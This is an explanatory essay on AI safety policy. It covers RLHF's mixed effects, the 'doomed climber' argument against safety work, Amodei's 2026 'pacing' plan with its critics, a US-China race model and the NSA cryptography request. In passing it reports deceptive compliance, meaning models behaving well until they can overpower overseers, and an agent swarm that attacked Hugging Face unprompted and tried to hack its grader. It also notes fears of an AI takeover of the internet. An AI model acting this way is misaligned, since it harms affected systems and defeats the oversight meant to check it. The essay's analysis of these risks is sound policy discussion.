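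If RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work did less harm and less good. If another team would have produced it a year later, Christiano's team gave companies a better product and safety researchers a better starting point one year early. The work was worthwhile only if researchers gained more from that year than they lost from the race.

Christiano thought they did. RLHF let researchers study failures in real systems, and several proposals for supervising more advanced AI build on it. He also argued that holding back useful methods makes later progress more sudden. If companies spend little on AI now because its products are clumsy, they can increase spending very quickly once someone fixes the problem. He would rather transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a sudden jump.

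Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems by training models to look well behaved, which could give companies the same false confidence that painted crossings gave pedestrians. Christiano replied that without RLHF, companies would have covered up the same faults in cruder ways, and that researchers can still study models trained without it. But he expected the basic method to run into trouble with more advanced systems, because people can't always judge the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers.

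RLHF's direct effect on catastrophic risk therefore depends mostly on whether the research that builds on it succeeds. Its commercial effect came much sooner. Like better brakes, RLHF improved performance as well as safety, so faster development probably offset some of the safety benefit. The estimates that it sped up development by a few weeks are guesses, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the safety benefit, so we can't tell whether RLHF made the world safer overall.

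### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work may be dangerous even if nobody responds to it. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

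Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: AI safety will fail at some point. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Comparison: safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Common Decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

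Together these claims imply that we should not make AI safer. Peltzman's drivers lost the benefit of their seat belts by driving faster, but AI developers would lose the benefit of safety measures just by carrying on as before. If AI becomes more powerful every year, a measure that postpones the first failure also makes that failure worse. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

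Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimists' argument that safety could improve faster than danger grows. They respond that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect control gets increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. They add that even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

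Other critics propose limiting the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and his co-authors accept ordinary measures of this kind but warn that they can also change when failures happen. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the year in which it occurs. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average, although the average year is still 10. They concede that some measures could still be a great idea, and compare these to handles fixed to a rock face, which make the climb safer and also give a falling climber something to grab.

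The remaining replies are about more than the first failure. AI's benefits may outweigh its disasters, or people may learn from each disaster. In the third reply, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. This example undermines Getting Worse, because the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to the total damage, but the paper treats it as a challenge to the Comparison premise.

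Cappelen and his co-authors say that a small AI disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and the final catastrophe may come sooner. The extra funding would be a form of risk compensation by investors, similar to the effect that critics attribute to RLHF.

The argument depends mostly on the premise Certain Failure. If failure is certain, a safety measure can change only when it happens, and a later failure is worse. But if the measure might prevent failure, the other premises aren't enough to show whether it does more harm than good. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 100,000. A measure that prevents a certain early failure but risks a later one reduces expected deaths if the chance of the later failure is less than 10%.

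A fallible safety system may never fail if its annual chance of failure falls fast enough. With a constant 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one failure within a century is 63%, and failure is practically certain eventually. But if the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety can keep improving like this, but they support their view mainly with analogies, such as the difficulty of hitting an ever smaller bullseye with a dart.

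Certain Failure also assumes that developers will keep making AI more powerful until something goes wrong. If governments or companies can stop development at a level they know how to control, a technique that keeps AI safe up to that level needn't lead to a worse failure later.

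## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). No leading lab paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

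That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. She thought only some countries would take part. The researchers who cared least about safety would then join labs in the other countries, whose governments would use the pause to get ahead. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would train their models on hardware abroad, and legal ones would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

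Companies have rented chips in Malaysia and Nvidia has redesigned its chips, which shows that she was right about what companies can do. But nobody has tried a pause, so we don't know how much of its benefit such responses would cancel.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thought the 2023 proposal made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 12 September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

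Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. But Amodei's case for more time doesn't depend on the exact date. He believes an extra year or two of safety research on today's models would greatly reduce the risk.

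He proposes "pacing", in which labs keep training models but improve them more slowly. The plan has three steps.

The first proposal is to let outside evaluators work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad.

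In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Such an agreement might break antitrust law, so the labs would need the US government's permission. Amodei also wants regulation to cover every American frontier lab, including any that refuse to cooperate.

The third step is coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. At the third level, the US and China would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this to the SALT agreements, which limited nuclear missiles from 1972.

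That precedent is not very encouraging, since the superpowers got around their cap on launchers by adding warheads. A speed limit would also be harder to check, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs, such as computing power, may be "gameable".

The evaluators are supposed to make cheating harder, but critics doubt their independence. The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners work for the regulator, while Anthropic invites its own evaluators and keeps some power to redact. METR, the non-profit that Anthropic chose, published findings in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The American Conservative's *Dario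 Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is also paying a second evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Even a fully independent evaluator in San Francisco couldn't tell the US government what a lab in Hangzhou was doing.

### What rivals and governments said and did

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

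Musk's qualification removes much of the benefit. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but its developer can still use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to slow down, and that companies already have a reason to prevent misbehaviour because they could be sued. The New Indian Express replies that lawsuits come only after the harm, and that some harms would be too large for any company to pay for.

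The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep Washington's monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Official relations were somewhat better, and during a state visit that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

| Party | Response to the September essay | Conduct |
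|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed and promised to admit evaluators | Released GPT-6 Sol ten days later |
| Google DeepMind | Expressed support | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Had reportedly lobbied Trump in August against an industry self-regulator |
| US government | Trump called the fears a "hoax" | Began a hotline with China and later recommended embedded evaluators |
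| Anthropic | Made the proposal | Admitted evaluators, but released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two stronger models in November |

The releases don't show that anyone broke a promise. Labs plan them months ahead, and OpenAI's only specific promise was about evaluators. Anthropic's head of research products, Dianne Penn, said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". But nobody who endorsed the plan in September named a rate of progress they would accept, so their support required very little of them.

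The Trump administration's conduct was more favourable than the president's words. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps on evaluators similar to Anthropic's. But letting inspectors into a lab doesn't slow it down, so a government can recommend it and still want to win a race.

### What Anthropic did alone

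In September, Infobae complained that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it but hadn't promised to slow down. Anthropic has since gone further. Part 2, which Amodei published on 30 November, describes several steps that the company had taken or was about to take:

- It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security.
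- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Some critics suspect that Anthropic was late and presented the delay as a safety measure. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, and said the reason was to protect the model from theft. That counts against the theory that Anthropic invented a safety reason in November, but an outsider can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready.

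Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay uses up half the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". So far there is no sign that another lab has copied the delay or sped up because of it, but rivals have had little time to do either.

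Amodei therefore wants Congress to bind all the American frontier labs. His outline for a law would require risk assessments before major training runs, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one. It would also block models whose capabilities had advanced beyond their safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the proposed wait is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic imposed on itself. The longer wait is consistent with his argument, because a wait that applies to every American lab doesn't change their ranking.

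Il Foglio is suspicious for the same reason, since a limit that Anthropic puts on itself becomes an advantage if the state extends it to less prepared competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but doesn't think the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to any rule a careful company supports, so it can't show whether this one would reduce risk.

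Labs could also respond to a legal wait in ways that weaken it. A lab could keep using its previous model for research while the new one sat idle, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days. It could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The agency enforcing the law would need to measure the total improvement over several models, much as the November chip rule adds together linked data centres.

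### How much of the lead a slowdown would use

Amodei says that slowing down must not let China overtake the US. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese labs carried on as before, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up nearly all of the current US lead of six and a half months.

This arithmetic probably overstates what the US would lose by slowing down, because a slower American frontier would give Chinese labs less to distil. Anthropic's pause on releases may have the same effect, since a Chinese company can't distil a model it can't query. But Chinese labs could respond by putting more effort into original research, and a government that sees its rival slowing down may decide to spend more on catching up.

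According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to this worry by arguing that the US has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

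### When the country behind would pause too

Roussel and colleagues, from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, model two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A pause in their model is temporary, and someone still wins eventually, but does so safely. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15% chance of ending in disaster for both states. The team chose the 15% figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers.

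Four other quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, so at $W=1$ the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, $C$, is how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of winning. It can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty, $\sigma$, is high when nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible or what it would take. A small lead then says little about who will win.

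If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$.

There are four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because each fears disaster more than defeat. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so either a joint pause or a race can last. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

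Let $\Delta=0.2$, $\sigma=0.2$, $W=1$ and $C=1$. The leader wins 73% of the time if both states make the same choice, and 56% if only the laggard races. The paper's formula then gives these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| Leader races | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. If the leader pauses, for example, the laggard gets 0.31 by racing and 0.27 by pausing. The result is Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The chance of disaster is then 6.6%, which is the laggard's 44% chance of winning multiplied by 15%.

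The laggard will join the pause if it comes to fear disaster enough. The condition is

$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

With these numbers, the right-hand side is about 1.57. If the laggard thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, racing against a paused leader is worth only 0.24 to it, so it pauses.

It would also pause if it thought that defeat was less terrible. With $C$ still at 1, $W$ only has to fall from 1 to about 0.78, so that a safe loser gets 22% of what the winner gets. A claim like "whoever wins AI, wins" discourages a pause if the other side takes it seriously, because it makes defeat seem worse.

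Greater certainty also encourages the laggard to race. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.1, the laggard will pause only if the cost of disaster is at least about 3.6. Forecasts that superintelligence is definitely achievable could therefore make a joint pause harder, unless they also convince governments that it is dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. But the polls are mostly American, and Beijing's belief matters most here. The model may also overstate the benefit of pausing, because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk. It also leaves out cheating, so a state that secretly raced during a joint pause would have to be analyzed separately.

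### Slowing at home while tightening controls abroad

The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document". The essay assumes that China won't stop, and proposes export controls to keep China from exploiting an American slowdown. The article objects that, in the model, the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of disaster, "not when its chip supply falls".

Chip controls can make the laggard less willing to pause. If they widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader wins 88% of the time when both pause, so the laggard gives up very little by taking the risk of not pausing. The harm a disaster would have to cause to persuade the laggard to pause rises from 1.57 to about 2.1.

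| How bad the laggard thinks disaster would be | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4, after chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good ($C=1$) | Laggard races, 6.6% chance of disaster | Laggard races, 3.3% chance of disaster |
| 1.8 times as bad ($C=1.8$) | Both pause, no disaster | Laggard races, 3.3% chance of disaster |

If the laggard would race anyway, the controls halve the risk because they make the laggard less likely to win. If it was frightened enough to pause, the controls bring back the risk that its pause had removed. Whether Amodei's combination helps or backfires in this model depends on how worried Beijing already is.

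The leader could avoid the reversal by making defeat less harmful to the loser. If a safe loser got 30% of the prize, the laggard with $C=1.8$ would pause even with the wider gap. But China would have to believe a promise to share the prize, and the US companies that support controls describe the contest in ways that make such a promise hard to believe. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. A Chinese official who reads this alongside a proposal for tighter chip controls could easily conclude, as Global Times did, that the aim is dominance.

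Global Times's response is weak evidence that the proposal changed minds in Beijing. Chinese officials and newspapers have for years described American technology policy as containment, and Global Times would probably have responded the same way to any plan that included export controls. The hotline suggests that the two governments can cooperate on narrow matters while the controls are in force.

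There is also a case for Amodei's order, which puts controls before a slowdown. Without controls, China could more easily exploit an American slowdown, so Washington would be less likely to agree to one. He might also reply that China has more reason to negotiate if it has no hope of catching up. The model can't be used to test that claim, because each state in it chooses once, without bargaining.

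AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before seeking an international deal. The US could then show China a working system of limits and inspections. A domestic slowdown that required some sacrifice from the US would also be some evidence that the aim wasn't only to win, though a 14-day wait is probably too short to persuade anyone of that.

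### The case for a full stop

Some people who fear AI as much as Amodei does think his plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After Part 2, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and that the driver needs to stop the car.

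He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. The legal version could therefore achieve roughly what he wants, but only if labs couldn't make useful progress during the waits.

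Mowshowitz instead objects that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best safety practices are badly inadequate, so competition to improve them doesn't justify encouraging the other race.

Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Supporters of an international halt accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits, but they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

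They disagree partly about how China would respond and partly about how dangerous the technology is. A halt by the US alone would give rivals the most time to catch up. Häggström's metaphor has only one car, so it leaves out these rivals. If there were several cars, stopping one would protect its passengers only if the others couldn't drag it over the edge. This favours an agreement among all the drivers, but driving at 85 km/h would still be unsafe while they negotiated.

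### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication secret. The labs had found weaknesses in existing systems. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says small, defined teams would continue the work in close coordination with the agency, a narrower request than the headlines suggested. A British security official confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

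On 5 December the labs issued a rare joint statement but announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In an essay that month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but also opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or with a few labs.

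The joint statement gives her view some support, since the two companies say they found weaknesses independently. But both are American frontier labs, so their success doesn't show that a lab six months behind could do the same today. Such a lab might be able to in six months.

Opponents of Amodei's plan make the same argument about rivals, which he and Altman both rejected when they called for slower frontier AI development. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Defenders who find a weakness first can replace the broken system before an attacker exploits it, so a pause could take away time they need. Being first to build a more powerful model also gives defenders a tool, but it creates the danger the slowdown is meant to contain.

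Secrecy also has limits, because researchers who hear that a valid discovery exists know there is something to find, even if they don't learn what it is. The NSA's request can delay the spread of the details, but it can't take back the news of the discovery. The delay is useful mainly if banks, governments and software companies use it to move to new systems. US security agencies called for faster upgrades that same week.
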